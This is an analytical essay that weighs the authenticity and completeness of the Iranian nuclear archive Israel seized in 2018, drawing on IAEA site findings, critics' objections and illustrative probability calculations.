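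The IAEA may have drawn its evidence from the archive. If so, its statement endorses what Israel found rather than adding a separate discovery. The endorsement is still significant because the agency is well placed to recognise its own papers. Iran accused the inspectors of defamation. In formal comments on the whole report, Iran called its content, tone and scope "highly objectionable" and complained that the agency had included irrelevant issues.

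## Whether the documents are authentic

In the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its formal reply to the IAEA's report of May 2025, Iran complained that the agency had relied on "forged documents" and on information from Israel. Iran has rejected the archive on the same ground since 2018. Israel had an obvious motive to make the papers look damaging, and outsiders cannot trace them from the Tehran safes to Israel, so the charge needs a proper answer. But forgery could mean two quite different things here, which leaves three hypotheses to compare:

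- **Genuine.** Iranian officials wrote the papers when they appear to have written them, though some of what they wrote may be false or exaggerated.
- **Wholly forged.** Mossad, or someone working for it, invented the papers.
- **Genuine with forged additions.** Mossad stole real records and then altered some of them or added pages of its own.

Forged pages added to a real archive are much harder to rule out than a complete forgery. A forger with thousands of real pages would have samples of every signature and stamp to copy, and could change the political meaning of the collection by adding a few pages. Most of the published debate is nevertheless about complete forgery.

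Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, has made the fullest case for doubt. In 2010 he argued that Israel had fabricated the "alleged studies" papers, which the United States had obtained in 2004. He later extended the argument to the archive, partly because he thought Netanyahu was reusing the same material.

### The wrong missile nose

The alleged studies papers include drawings of up to 18 ways to fit a payload into the re-entry vehicle of the Shahab-3 missile. The drawings show the vehicle as a plain cone. But on 11 August 2004, Iran tested a missile with a different nose, shaped more like a baby's bottle.

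Porter argues from the dates. Michael Elleman, the lead author of a study of Iranian missiles, estimated that the new design was introduced two to five years before that test, so in 2002 at the latest, and told Porter that outsiders had no information about the new nose until the test. The earliest papers on the warhead redesign date from March 2003. Porter concludes that Iranian engineers would by then have drawn the new shape, and that only a foreign forger would still have been drawing the old one.

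Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010, told Porter that the people who made the drawings worked for Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, not for the missile programme, and that they may have received their orders before the missile programme changed its design. Porter answers the first point with a letter of 3 March 2003 from the same collection, in which Fakhrizadeh asks the missile manufacturer to transfer data promptly. But the request implies that Fakhrizadeh's staff did not yet have the data, so the letter fits Heinonen's explanation at least as well as Porter's.

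Another reply is that the AMAD timetable could have given real engineers a reason to draw the old nose. According to the seized schedules, Project 110 was to deliver its warheads by March 2004, five months before the new missile's first known flight. Managers who took that deadline seriously would have designed for the missile they already had. A reader who thinks the schedules are forged will not accept them as evidence, though the explanation remains possible.

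Porter's argument about range is stronger. The Shahab-3 could fly only 800 to 1,000 kilometres, while the new missile could carry conventional explosives 1,500 to 1,600 kilometres and so reach Israel. It is odd that Iran would design its first nuclear warhead for the shorter-range missile. This lowers confidence in the drawings somewhat, but it is far from the proof of fraud that Porter takes it to be.

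It also has limited bearing on the archive. In his later article, carried by Defend Democracy Press, Porter writes that Netanyahu displayed one of these drawings in his April 2018 speech. He sees this as a forger repeating an old mistake. But if the older papers were genuine, Iran's own archive would probably contain the same drawings.

### Other doubts about the older papers

Porter also makes several arguments about uranium conversion, the chemical processing that prepares uranium for enrichment. The alleged studies papers assign this work to the military side and to Kimia Maadan, the supposed contractor at the Gchine mine. Porter finds this "highly implausible" because Iran's civilian Atomic Energy Organization had worked on conversion for over a decade and had begun building a conversion plant in 1999. Iranian officials also spotted technical mistakes in the process diagram, and Heinonen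 conceded that it had "technical inconsistencies".

These doubts were reasonable in 2010 but look much weaker now, because inspectors have since found processed uranium at Varamin, which the IAEA believes was a small conversion plant belonging to the military programme.

Porter's most specific objection is about a code number. The papers describe the conversion work as part of a military "Project 5", but records that Iran gave the IAEA in 2008 show that the Atomic Energy Organization had approved a "project 5/15" at the Gchine uranium mine on 25 August 1999. An internal IAEA paper dated the start of the warhead programme to early 2002, more than two years later. Porter infers that forgers borrowed a real code without knowing how early Iran had assigned it.

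The archive offers a different explanation. It dates the AMAD plan to about 1999 and includes a record of the military handing Gchine over to the civilian organisation in 2003. If that is right, the number belonged to the military project from the start, and the records that Iran supplied in 2008 were part of the cover story. Using one disputed collection to defend another would be circular, but this account has some independent support because Iran's public register of legal notices backs the date that the seized papers give for the closure of the mine's supposed contractor.

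The best example of a genuine document with possible additions is also among the older papers. In May 2003 an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan about delivering a control system. Iran confirmed that the letter was real and gave the IAEA a copy from the company's files. The copy from the American collection had handwritten notes mentioning the leadership of the missile project, and Iran's copy had none.

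Porter suggests that someone obtained a harmless business letter and wrote the incriminating notes on it. An official may instead have annotated one copy and filed a clean one. If the archive is genuine, Fakhrizadeh, at least, seems to have written on letters he received. With only the two copies to compare, nobody can tell which explanation is right. The same uncertainty affects some of the archive's most striking evidence, such as the date in blue ink on the contractor's closure notice.

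Porter also questions the papers' authenticity because of how they reached the West. Karsten Voigt, a former senior German foreign ministry official, told him in 2013 that the source was a member of the MEK, the Iranian exile group. Voigt said senior German intelligence officers found neither the source nor the material credible. He had already told the Wall Street Journal in 2004 that a dissident group had supplied the information.

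Porter's further inference, from the MEK's involvement to an Israeli forgery, is weaker. His main precedent is the MEK's 2002 announcement of the nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, based on information that several sources say came from Israel. That information was true, so the precedent shows that Israel may have used the MEK to hide where its intelligence came from, but not that it used the group to spread fabrications.

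The IAEA was divided over whether the older papers were authentic. David Albright confirmed in 2008 that the office of the agency's then director, Mohamed ElBaradei, considered them forgeries. Heinonen thought them credible but told Porter that he had never claimed they were genuine. Slavin (2011) reported that by 2011 the agency also had other evidence, including material from a foreign scientist who had worked on the programme.

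### Missing letterheads and registry marks

Tariq Rauf, who from 2001 to 2011 headed an IAEA office that coordinated verification policy, raised a more practical objection to the archive. He told Porter, in the investigation carried by Defend Democracy Press, that Iran is "a highly bureaucratized system", so he would expect letters to have a proper letterhead, the date of receipt, and the names of the official and department responsible. The papers the Washington Post published had none of these. They did have a rubber stamp with numbers for a record, a file and a binder, but Porter says Mossad could easily have made one.

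Rauf's expectation makes most sense for correspondence. Much of the published material is slides, tables, progress reports and minutes, which staff would often keep without registering them as incoming mail. The Post also published only a few of some 55,000 pages. The managers of a secret weapons project had good reason to keep the ministry's name off their papers, just as they used code names for their sites.

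Defenders of the alleged studies papers had another answer to the same complaint, but it does not work for the archive. A senior IAEA official told Porter in 2009 that governments often remove markings from stolen papers before sharing them, so that the other side cannot tell which copy leaked. This does happen. The neutron plan that the Times of London published in 2009 looked like a photocopy, but a columnist at the paper later explained that it had been retyped. In 2018, however, Israel announced that it had taken the originals. Iran knew which safes were empty, so removing routine office marks would have protected very little.

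Forgeries that inspectors have detected offer a comparison for the archive. Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director, describes two cases in a commentary for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. In 1995 the agency received documents through the Sunday Times that purported to show Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. Inspectors soon found mistakes in the markings, classifications and dates, along with language errors that a native speaker would not make. Inspections in Iraq later that year confirmed that the programme had not resumed.

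Kelley's other case is the neutron plan that the Times published. ElBaradei rejected it because it had no clear source, date or markings. Its Farsi contained errors of style, and it seemed to have been typed with Arabic software. Retyping outside Iran might explain the missing markings and perhaps the software. It would also mean that readers never saw the original, so the plan is weaker evidence of Iranian research after 2003 than its contents alone would suggest.

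Both of these were small sets of papers, and readers found mistakes in their details. Porter does not identify a wrong date, an impossible signature or a mistake in Farsi in the archive. Missing letterheads are a fair reason to ask for more documents, but they are weak evidence of forgery, because a letterhead would have been one of the easier things to copy for a forger with access to real Iranian letters, as Mossad surely had.

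### Would Israel have exposed its source?

Paul Pillar and Graham Fuller, two former CIA officials who had both been responsible for Middle East analysis, doubted Israeli officials' account of the raid, in which an informant guided the team to the right safes. Pillar told Porter that Israel would normally put the long-term protection of such a source first, and that the story "does seem fishy". Fuller called the claim about the safes "dubious" and thought the whole thing "may be somewhat fabricated".

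Their point about protecting sources is generally sound, but Netanyahu's speech added little to the danger an informant already faced, especially if he had left Iran. Even without the speech, the Iranians would have found the cut safes the next morning and started looking for the person who had talked. Israeli officials may also have invented an informant, or moved him to a different job, to protect someone else. The conflicting accounts of the raid suggest that some details are wrong, but the documents could still be authentic even if the story of how Mossad found them is false.

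Pillar and Fuller also spoke before 2021, when Mohsen Rezaei and President Rouhani acknowledged a theft. Those acknowledgments make it very hard to maintain that there was no raid. A real theft does not prove that every page Israel displayed came from it, but it makes complete forgery an odd choice, because Mossad would have had to steal real nuclear papers and then invent different ones to display.

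### The originals

Porter's strongest argument against the archive's authenticity is that Israel has not let independent specialists test the originals. Such tests can check the age of the paper and ink, and show whether a signature was handwritten or printed and whether someone added a note later.

According to Defend Democracy Press, Albright and Heinonen received slides with reproductions or excerpts. Matthew Bunn of the Harvard team told Porter that the team had "paged through a bit" of one binder of original papers, which dealt with Iran's relations with the IAEA. Porter adds that the team saw no originals about weapons work. Bunn also said the team was not attempting any forensic analysis.

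Israel has a good reason to restrict pages that contain warhead designs, but that reason does not apply to a workshop's building records or a letter about who attends a meeting. Israel could give a laboratory a few dozen originals of this kind without helping anyone build a bomb. Bergman reported that Mossad took the originals partly so that outsiders could examine them, which makes it more surprising that none of the outside groups that have described the papers reports any laboratory tests.

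Porter goes too far when he suggests that Israel delayed giving copies to the IAEA until its political campaign had succeeded. He cites Bunn as saying that the agency received the full set only in November 2019, but Arnold and colleagues, including Bunn, had written in April 2019 that the agency already had it. The April account is more likely to be right because it was published at the time. Arnold and colleagues attribute the earlier delay to special arrangements for weapon design information, which only cleared staff from states with nuclear weapons could see.

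### What outside readers could judge

The Harvard team had no Farsi readers and no specialists in authentication, and Israeli officials chose what it saw. Arnold and colleagues therefore write that they "cannot validate the authenticity of the materials with certainty". They also could not tell whether the rest of the archive contained innocent explanations for some of the work.

The team still thought there was a "convincing case that the archive is real", because of its scope and detail and because it fitted the public record. Their judgement carries some weight because the team included a former CIA officer with 23 years' service and a former senior official of the US nuclear weapons agency. According to Kindler in *NTI Seminar*, it also included both sceptics and supporters of the nuclear deal, so its members did not share a political reason to believe Israel.

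However, agreement with the public record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a competent forger would have read the IAEA's reports and made the new papers match them. The same problem affects some of the comparisons with satellite images. The plan of the uranium factory at Parchin matches a real tunnel, but Israeli intelligence already knew about the tunnel and could have drawn a plan to fit. The most useful details are those that a forger is unlikely to have known, or could not have arranged, and that somebody else later confirmed.

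The translation check by Albright's institute protects well against slanted wording, but it cannot show who wrote the Farsi. A professional translator might well notice the sort of clumsy language that gave away earlier forgeries. The institute mentions none, but it does not say that it asked the translator to look for it. Albright and colleagues also warn, in a footnote to their October 2018 paper on the restructuring of the AMAD plan, that some of the information was "still to be fully vetted".

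David Sanger and Ronen Bergman reported in the New York Times in July 2018 that American and British intelligence officials believed the archive was genuine after checking it against documents they had earlier obtained from spies and defectors. A forger would have struggled to match papers he had never seen. But the officials were anonymous, and neither government published its comparison. If the earlier documents included the alleged studies papers, a match would also fail to persuade anyone who thinks Israel forged those too.

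In April 2019 the Harvard team understood that the US government and the IAEA were still working to confirm the papers' authenticity. Israel had also given the entire collection to Britain and France, which both wanted to keep the nuclear deal and so had good reason to expose a forgery. Neither is known to have disputed any of the papers. Their silence is only modest evidence of authenticity, because governments can keep quiet about an ally's conduct for many reasons. But it does make a crude or complete forgery less likely, since specialists in several countries would have had to miss or conceal the signs of one in tens of thousands of invented pages, thousands of them handwritten.

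### Four sites and where the leads came from

Inspectors can check some of the documents without examining the originals by visiting the places described in them. The IAEA did this in 2019 and 2020 at three undeclared sites, where it found man-made uranium particles. It was also investigating a fourth site then.

Not all of these leads came from the archive, and the agency rarely names its suppliers. The table gives the most likely connections.

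| Site | When it came up | Apparent link to the seized material | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Public sources, May 2003 | Evidence of a uranium metal disc, which the IAEA identified in 2019 | Nothing to sample, because Iran had cleared the site |
| Marivan | The IAEA had the name by 2015 | Photographs that showed where the site was | Depleted uranium particles |
| Varamin | IAEA questions, August 2019 | Photographs; the archive calls it the "Tehran Plant" | Man-made particles of natural uranium |
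| Turquzabad | Public sources, September 2018 | None known | Natural and enriched uranium particles |

Iran International reports the archive's name for Varamin. For Marivan, the best evidence of the source is Iran's complaint, in its formal reply, that Israel had supplied the photographs. They may have come from other Israeli intelligence, but the seized material is the most obvious source.

### The second warehouse

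In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept equipment from its weapons programme in a different Tehran warehouse, at Turquzabad. He claimed that the warehouse had also held 15 kilograms of radioactive material and that Iran had since removed it.

Satellite images support part of this. According to Arnold and colleagues, they clearly show that Iran took a large amount of material out of the site in the months after Netanyahu's April speech about the archive. The IAEA dates the removal of containers and the cleaning of the site to between July 2018 and February 2019, and saw signs of scraping and landscaping from early November. The timing suggests that the speech alarmed someone in Tehran, perhaps because the stolen papers dealt with the programme whose equipment was in the containers. Iran says the site was an ordinary scrapyard, where containers come and go.

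Inspectors visited in February 2019. They found no equipment, but their samples contained processed natural uranium, and later analysis also found enriched particles, some with as much as 18% U-235. Iran suggested that scrap from a declared uranium plant had caused the contamination. The agency rejected this explanation because the particles lacked impurities common at that plant. It has no explanation of its own for the 18% particles.

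The Turquzabad find is only indirect evidence that the archive is authentic. The archive's papers largely end around 2006, and the IAEA believes that Iran used Turquzabad as a store from 2009 to 2018, so the papers can hardly have named it. The Harvard team asked about the warehouse and saw no evidence beyond what was in Netanyahu's speech. The find shows that Israeli intelligence had accurate information about leftovers from an undeclared nuclear programme, but a service with such information could write very convincing false papers as well as release genuine ones.

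### Varamin and Marivan

The particles from Varamin and Marivan are better evidence about the documents, because photographs led the inspectors there. The IAEA compared the photographs, which were taken on the ground, with commercial satellite images. The outline of the mountains helped to identify Marivan, which is near the town of Abadeh. When inspectors visited both sites in 2020, they compared the photographs with the terrain and the remaining buildings and confirmed the match.

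The agency has concluded that Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 and may have carried out further conversion on a laboratory scale. Iran demolished most of it in 2004. According to the agency, workers closing the site sorted equipment into 13 containers, marked five "essential" and eight "non-essential", and recorded which items were the most contaminated. Inspectors first saw the site 16 years later, so this detail must have come from Iranian records or from people who had been there. The agency also believes that the containers eventually went to Turquzabad, and says that samples from the two sites support this.

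Iran first suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated Varamin and later said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical. The agency found nothing in the samples or satellite images to support this. The Permanent Mission of Iran replied that failing to find the chemical does not prove that nobody made it. That is true, but it does not explain the uranium. The mission also said that the documents about the plant were fabricated and that the satellite image of the containers was poor.

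Iran's conduct at Marivan may be more revealing than the particles. The IAEA saw demolition begin at the site's support area in July 2019, immediately after it had told Iran about the Turquzabad samples. It did not ask Iran about Marivan until August. If the archive was genuine, Iran knew what the stolen papers contained and could guess where inspectors would go next, but it had no obvious reason to hurry if Israel had invented them. Iran says that scrap collectors took the abandoned buildings apart for their iron, which is possible but would make the timing a striking coincidence.

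The particles from Marivan are less conclusive than those from Varamin. Iran attributed the Marivan particles to mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2023 the agency stopped treating them as an open question, but said this did not mean the matter was resolved.

### The uranium that matched

The IAEA's work on Lavisan-Shian, where Iran demolished the buildings years ago, provides a more technical check on the documents. In 2019 the agency found indications that workers had drilled into a disc of uranium metal in 2003 at an unknown place in Iran, which it later identified as Lavisan-Shian. It now believes that about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal were available there and came from experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran between 1995 and 2000.

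The IAEA reached this conclusion mainly by comparing chemical analyses in the information it had received about Lavisan-Shian with those Iran had supplied in 2003, after admitting to the laboratory experiments. The results and methods pointed to the same material, as did the metal's appearance in photographs and videos. Forged documents could have matched only if the forger had seen the confidential data Iran gave the agency. An intelligence service could conceivably have obtained that data, but building it into a forgery would have taken unusual foresight.

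Inspectors also found that uranium was missing from the laboratory. In 2014 the agency had attributed a discrepancy in the laboratory's uranium to measurement error. In 2022 Iran dissolved the old metal and waste, which allowed much more accurate measurements, and these showed a gap far larger than error could explain. Nearly all of the laboratory's metal had come from a single foreign shipment with a distinctive mixture of uranium isotopes, and inspectors had found particles with the same mixture at Turquzabad. These findings show that Iran had more uranium metal than it had declared, as it must have had if the account of secret experiments is true, but they don't prove that the missing uranium went to Lavisan-Shian.

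In a report dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of a past "structured" programme (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). The agency's Board noted the conclusion "with concern" in a resolution twelve days later (IAEA, 2025).

The IAEA did not certify the archive or mention it by name. It said that it had evaluated all the information available to it, including Iran's declarations, its own inspections, public sources and information from other states. Iran exaggerates when it says that the main findings come "entirely" from Israeli material, because the samples and uranium measurements are the agency's own. But Iran is right that the findings are not independent of Israel, since inspectors probably relied on Israeli information to know where to look and what the sites had been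 for.

### How much should a uranium particle count?

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a discovery can establish. Suppose some papers describe secret uranium work at a site inspectors have never visited. If the papers are genuine, the chance of finding a trace there might be 0.5, since the owners may have cleaned up well. If someone invented the papers and picked the site without knowing what happened there, the chance might be 0.02. Finding a trace would then favour genuine papers over papers invented without that knowledge by 0.5 to 0.02, or 25 to 1.

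Now consider a forger who knows from real intelligence that the site was nuclear, and adds false pages about what happened there. The inspectors would be as likely to find a trace as if every page were genuine. A reader who began by giving the three hypotheses equal chances would end up as follows:

| Hypothesis | Chance at the start | Chance of a trace | Chance after a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 33% | 0.5 | 49% |
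| Wholly invented | 33% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Forged pages added to true intelligence | 33% | 0.5 | 49% |

The discovery almost rules out complete invention but doesn't help distinguish between the other two possibilities. Starting with equal probabilities for all three probably overstates the chance of forgery, but different starting probabilities would not change this result.

Finding nothing at a site would have been much weaker evidence than a discovery. The chance of finding nothing is 0.5 if the papers are genuine and 0.98 if they are invented, so an empty search would favour invention by only about 2 to 1. Two independent discoveries would favour genuine papers by 625 to 1, but the finds at Varamin and Marivan probably came from the same supplier, so their combined weight should be lower.

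Iran's claim of sabotage matters because the possibility of planted uranium raises the chance, otherwise 0.02, that inspectors would find a trace even if the papers were invented. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that whoever invented the papers could also plant uranium at the site, and that inspectors would be sure to find it. The chance of a trace would then rise to about 0.22, and finding one would favour genuine papers by little more than 2 to 1.

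Iran has given little reason to take that chance seriously. In May 2025 it told the IAEA that a secret network of Iranians and foreigners might have contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad, and presented official papers in Farsi, material from Western media and two printed emails. The agency found this evidence insufficient. The agency had also asked whether the security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded any intruders. Iran replied that it had installed the cameras only after the site appeared in the news, but the agency says earlier photographs, some of them from Iranian media, show them already in place. Iran denies that such photographs exist.

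The isotopes also count against the sabotage theory. To contaminate Turquzabad, saboteurs would have needed uranium matching the metal from the Tehran laboratory, where the declared stock had been under IAEA seal since 2003. Natural uranium like that found at Varamin would have been easier to obtain, but saboteurs would still have had to choose a site that Iran had demolished in 2004 and that matched photographs the agency already had.

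Complete forgery is therefore very unlikely. Forged additions are harder to assess, because uranium in the soil at Varamin cannot confirm a slide about five warheads or a remark at a meeting in Tehran. The best check for a planted page is whether it agrees with the other documents. The slide agrees fairly well, since its ten-kiloton yield also appears in the minutes on choosing a test site, and the schedules repeat the goal of five devices. The remarks from the 2003 meetings agree with the restructuring paper but have less support, because outsiders have only Israeli excerpts of them.

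Inspectors are unlikely to gather more evidence in Iran soon. The agency withdrew them after the attacks of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it (IAEA (2025)). Israel could still submit the originals of the most important pages for forensic tests, which would not require Iran's consent.

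## How complete the seized record is and who could examine it

Even if every seized page is genuine, the collection could mislead readers because of what it leaves out. Iran decided which records to keep, Mossad decided which safes to open, and Israeli officials decided what to show and to whom. Those officials and the people they briefed then decided what to publish. A subject that seems to be missing could have been left out at any of these stages.

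### What Iran kept

Moment's *How the Mossad Recovered a Secret Iranian Archive* (2018), by the Israeli journalist Yossi Melman, reports that the records were once scattered across dozens of offices and laboratories, including university physics and chemistry departments. The collectors could gather only what each place had kept. Business Today's *Before missiles came Mossad* (2026) reports that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the AMAD plan, then separated the papers Iran had disclosed from those still secret. Arnold and colleagues describe hundreds of carefully indexed binders, and discs that were less orderly and repeated some material.

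An Israeli intelligence officer told Melman that Iran wanted to hide the records from inspectors and its own public, and to preserve the know-how for later use. If the officer is right about the know-how, the people who assembled the archive had more reason to keep designs and test results than records of arguments about whether Iran should have a bomb.

Melman also reports that the archive held many papers from the civilian nuclear programme, and that Mossad knew this before the raid and left them behind. If so, Israel may have seized well over a fifth of the weapons records. But an innocent explanation for some of the work would most likely be in the civilian files.

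### How much is a fifth?

*Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington group critical of the nuclear deal, gives the Israeli estimate of the share of the archive seized as 20 to 50 percent. Calculating that share requires knowing the size of the whole archive, and the wide range suggests that officials were unsure how much they had left behind.

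Bob and Evyatar report that the agents opened six safes, which is compatible with Bergman's earlier figure of "less than ten." *How Israel, in dark of night, torched its way to Iran’s nuclear*, a New York Times report from July 2018 reprinted by Protothema, also says the agents left many of the 32 safes untouched. Six is therefore the best available number, though they may have opened as many as nine.

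The number of folders is another reason to doubt that a fifth of the safes yielded a fifth of the pages. If the 114 seized folders came from six safes, each safe yielded an average of 19 folders of about 480 pages each. Nineteen binders that thick fill perhaps a metre and a half of shelf, which is not much for a safe 2.7 metres high. Either the safes were far from full or the agents left some of the contents behind.

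### What a random sample would have missed

If Mossad had taken a random fifth of the archive's documents, each document would have had an 80% chance of being left behind. For a subject covered by ten separate documents, the chance that all ten were left behind would be about 11% (0.8^10). Readers could then be fairly confident that the seized material contained some trace of any well-documented subject.

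But Iran kept the files in safes, and Mossad emptied some and left others shut. If the agents had opened six of the 32 at random, the chance of missing a subject stored in a single safe would have been 26/32, or 81%, however many documents on the subject that safe held. For a subject divided between two safes, the chance of missing both would have been 26/32 × 25/31, or 66%. The table extends the calculation and shows how much the uncertainty about the number of safes affects the result.

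| Safes holding papers on the subject | Chance of missing it if Mossad opened six | Chance of missing it if Mossad opened nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 72% |
| 2 | 66% | 51% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 8% | 2% |

The way Iran filed its papers therefore mostly determines whether the collection is likely to cover a subject. A large project that sent reports to several departments would probably have left papers in several safes, while a small, secret one might have had all its papers in a single safe.

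### Choosing the safes on inside information

Israel Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that intelligence steered the Mossad team towards "specific safes". *How Israel, in the dark of night, stole Iran's nuclear secrets*, a forum's copy of press coverage, says Mossad had learned the location and general contents of all 32 safes.

Good information makes thieves more likely to get records on the subjects they want and less likely to get records on anything else. Suppose an informant gave Mossad a 90% chance of opening the safe with the warhead designs. Its chance of missing them would be 10%, compared with 81% if it picked six of the 32 safes at random. But if Mossad chose five safes in advance and picked the sixth at random from the other 27, it would have a 96% chance of missing a subject stored in one of those 27.

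If authentic, the seized material is good evidence of what Iran did, but an activity's absence from it is poor evidence that Iran didn't do it. Mossad went looking for weapons papers, so no one can use their share of the seized material to estimate their share of the whole archive. If someone did rearrange the warehouse the day before the raid, as Israel Hayom reported, Mossad's information may have been partly out of date and its selection closer to random.

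The discs are the least selective part of the haul, because the agents took them without selecting by subject, although they still came from the safes that Mossad had chosen. Comparing the discs with the binders would help show whether the binders give a lopsided picture, but Arnold and colleagues do not report doing this.

Melman writes that Mossad hoped to prove that Iran had continued military nuclear work after signing the nuclear deal, but found no document indicating this. Since Mossad was looking for such documents, their absence is some evidence that the work did not continue. It is not strong evidence, because the warehouse stored the records of an old programme, and an organisation still doing research would probably keep its current files in its own offices.

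### Can management papers fill the gap?

According to Kindler, Israeli officials were confident that they had a "representative sample" because many of the documents covered the whole programme. The sample cannot be representative in the statistical sense, since Mossad chose the safes. A better argument for the officials' confidence is that budgets, schedules and organisation charts list projects whose own files may still be in Tehran, so a reader can tell roughly what is missing.

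A Western intelligence source told Bergman, for his Ynet article, that analysts had known about various Iranian programmes for years without always understanding their context, and that the seized papers showed how the AMAD projects had turned into later ones.

The planned purchase of enriched uranium and the AMAD plan's own centrifuges are a fair test of Israel's claim. The seized record shows both activities but, as far as outsiders know, omits what an investigator would most want to learn, such as the intended seller or the test site. The claim is therefore plausible for the plan's outline but much weaker for its details.

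The management papers also cover only work the managers oversaw, so they may not list work by the civilian Atomic Energy Organization or anything that began after the halt order. FDD concludes that the IAEA probably has further gaps in its knowledge, because the seized part of the archive revealed so many unknown sites and activities. This is hard to reconcile with the Israeli conclusion, because if the management papers name every important site, the unopened safes should mostly add detail.

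Israel could help settle the question of completeness without publishing anything dangerous. Iran indexed the binders, and some published pages have stamps with record, file and binder numbers. If Israel released a list of the numbers on the material it holds, along with any index it has, outsiders could see which parts of the series are missing.

### The main gaps

The largest gap is the period after the mid-2000s, when most of the documents end. Researchers can learn little from the archive about the decade before the nuclear deal, except that Iran kept it. Bergman's source thought Iran was preserving the knowledge for possible later use. That is likely, but governments also keep records of programmes they have no plan to revive.

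Outsiders have also seen no document that dates or explains the original decision to build weapons. One document records that a senior council approved the plan, but Arnold and colleagues say that if the archive contains the date, nobody showed it to them. They found nothing showing how Iranian leaders expected to keep such a large programme secret until it was finished, or whether those leaders had weighed the risk of a military attack. Such papers may never have existed, they may have stayed in the supreme leader's office, or Israel may have them.

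Some technical gaps may come from the Harvard team's briefing rather than from the archive. The team wanted to know how Iran had acquired the casting and machining equipment for its tunnel at Parchin, and thought the archive might hold the answer, but had no chance to pursue it. The team saw no sign of serious casting work with real uranium. The IAEA later concluded that workers had drilled into a uranium disc in 2003, but that falls far short of casting a weapon core. The team also could not tell whether engineers had ever joined the centrifuges into cascades, the linked groups that enrichment requires.

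Israeli officials also told the team that the documents pointed to undeclared nuclear material in Iran, but did not show the evidence. The officials apparently considered the material unimportant except as a breach of Iran's legal obligations. Arnold and colleagues were puzzled that Iran would take such a risk over unimportant material.

### Papers that might help Iran

The most important gap for fairness is that outsiders could not search the archive for evidence in Iran's favor. Arnold and colleagues write that they could not judge whether it contains "exculpatory information" for some of the activities. Iran has said, for example, that it developed fast-acting detonators for the oil and gas industry and for the safety of conventional weapons. An old contract with an oil company would support that account, but the team's briefing did not cover detonators, so the team had no opportunity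 to ask for one.

According to FDD, the archive contains "deception folders", in which Iranian officials recorded what they had told inspectors so that they could keep their story consistent. A reader who found a civilian explanation in the archive would therefore have to check whether it was the real purpose of the work or a copy of the cover story.

Iran is in the best position to correct a misleading selection. It presumably kept whatever Mossad left behind, and Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA safeguards, told Melman he believed Iran also had copies of what Mossad took. But Iran says the archive is a fabrication, so it could hardly publish the rest without contradicting itself. Its failure to produce exculpatory papers is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

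### Who saw what

According to Melman, Cohen took a copy of the documents to Washington in early March 2018 and showed it to Mike Pompeo, then CIA director. British, French and German intelligence officers came to Israel to see the material after Netanyahu's speech, and access after that varied greatly.

| Readers | What they received | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Full copies | They have published no detailed assessment |
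| IAEA | A full copy | Only some staff may read the weapon designs |
| Germany | Access for visiting intelligence officers, reportedly to the whole collection | Arnold and colleagues do not list Germany among the states with full copies |
| Russia, China | A view of the material or a briefing | No report that they received full copies |
| Arnold and colleagues | A briefing, selected copies and a few originals | No Farsi readers; Israel blurred design details |
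| Albright's institute | Selected documents and slide decks | Israel made the selection |
| Three American reporters | A viewing and some copies | Israel chose the documents |

The New York Times reporters acknowledged that Israel could have left out exculpatory material. Israeli officials told them some papers had been withheld to avoid helping others build weapons. The officials also held back the documents that would show where Iran's foreign help came from, so the claim about foreign experts is among the hardest for outsiders to test.

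Readers with full copies can look for evidence against the Israeli interpretation, but everyone else can assess only what Israel shows them. This difference would matter less if one of the governments had published its own study.

Israel has also shown different documents to different people. In 2019 the Harvard team had only Israeli officials' word that Iran had penetrated the IAEA. The Wall Street Journal's later article *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* described seized documents the newspaper had reviewed, in which Iranian officials credited "intelligence methods" for obtaining the agency's reports. The seized material evidently contains some of what the Harvard report lacks.

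### The IAEA's copy

The IAEA received the full set of documents months after its first briefings, once it had agreed with Israel that only cleared staff from nuclear-armed states could see the weapon designs. The agency employs people from many countries, and a usable design could help a state without nuclear weapons build them.

Limiting access to cleared staff from nuclear-armed states protects the designs, but it leaves very few people able to check the archive's most disputed technical claim, that Iran had finished and frozen a warhead design. Taken literally, the rule would have excluded even the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency at the time, Yukiya Amano, because he was Japanese. He would have had to rely on the handful of staff who were cleared.

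Other sources from early 2019 are vaguer than the Harvard report about the full handover. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported in April that Israel had shared "some or all" of the material. Landau and Asculai (2019), in *Iran's Nuclear Archives Must Not Be Ignored*, write that Israel made the archive available to the agency in early 2018, which may refer to an offer or the first briefings.

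The IAEA almost certainly had the full set by April 2019, when the Harvard team described the handover, so Porter's date of November 2019 is too late. It may be a slip for November 2018, before the team visited Israel in January 2019, but that is a guess.

### May inspectors act on stolen papers?

After Netanyahu's speech, the IAEA's spokesperson said the agency evaluates "all safeguards-relevant information available to it" and does not discuss that information in public (IAEA). Under this approach, the agency considers whether information is relevant and credible, and it can use stolen material. It had already spent years investigating the "alleged studies" papers, which US intelligence had acquired covertly. In 2002 it wrote to Iran within days of an exile group's announcement about Natanz and Arak.

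A tip can justify a request to visit a site, even though it does not prove a violation. Under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, the agency can ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. FDD notes that the agency had done this only twice, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993, and that the agreement sets no deadline for the state to let inspectors in. The Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying when Israel seized the files, is much more practical because it lets the agency request access at 24 hours' notice, with its reasons in writing.

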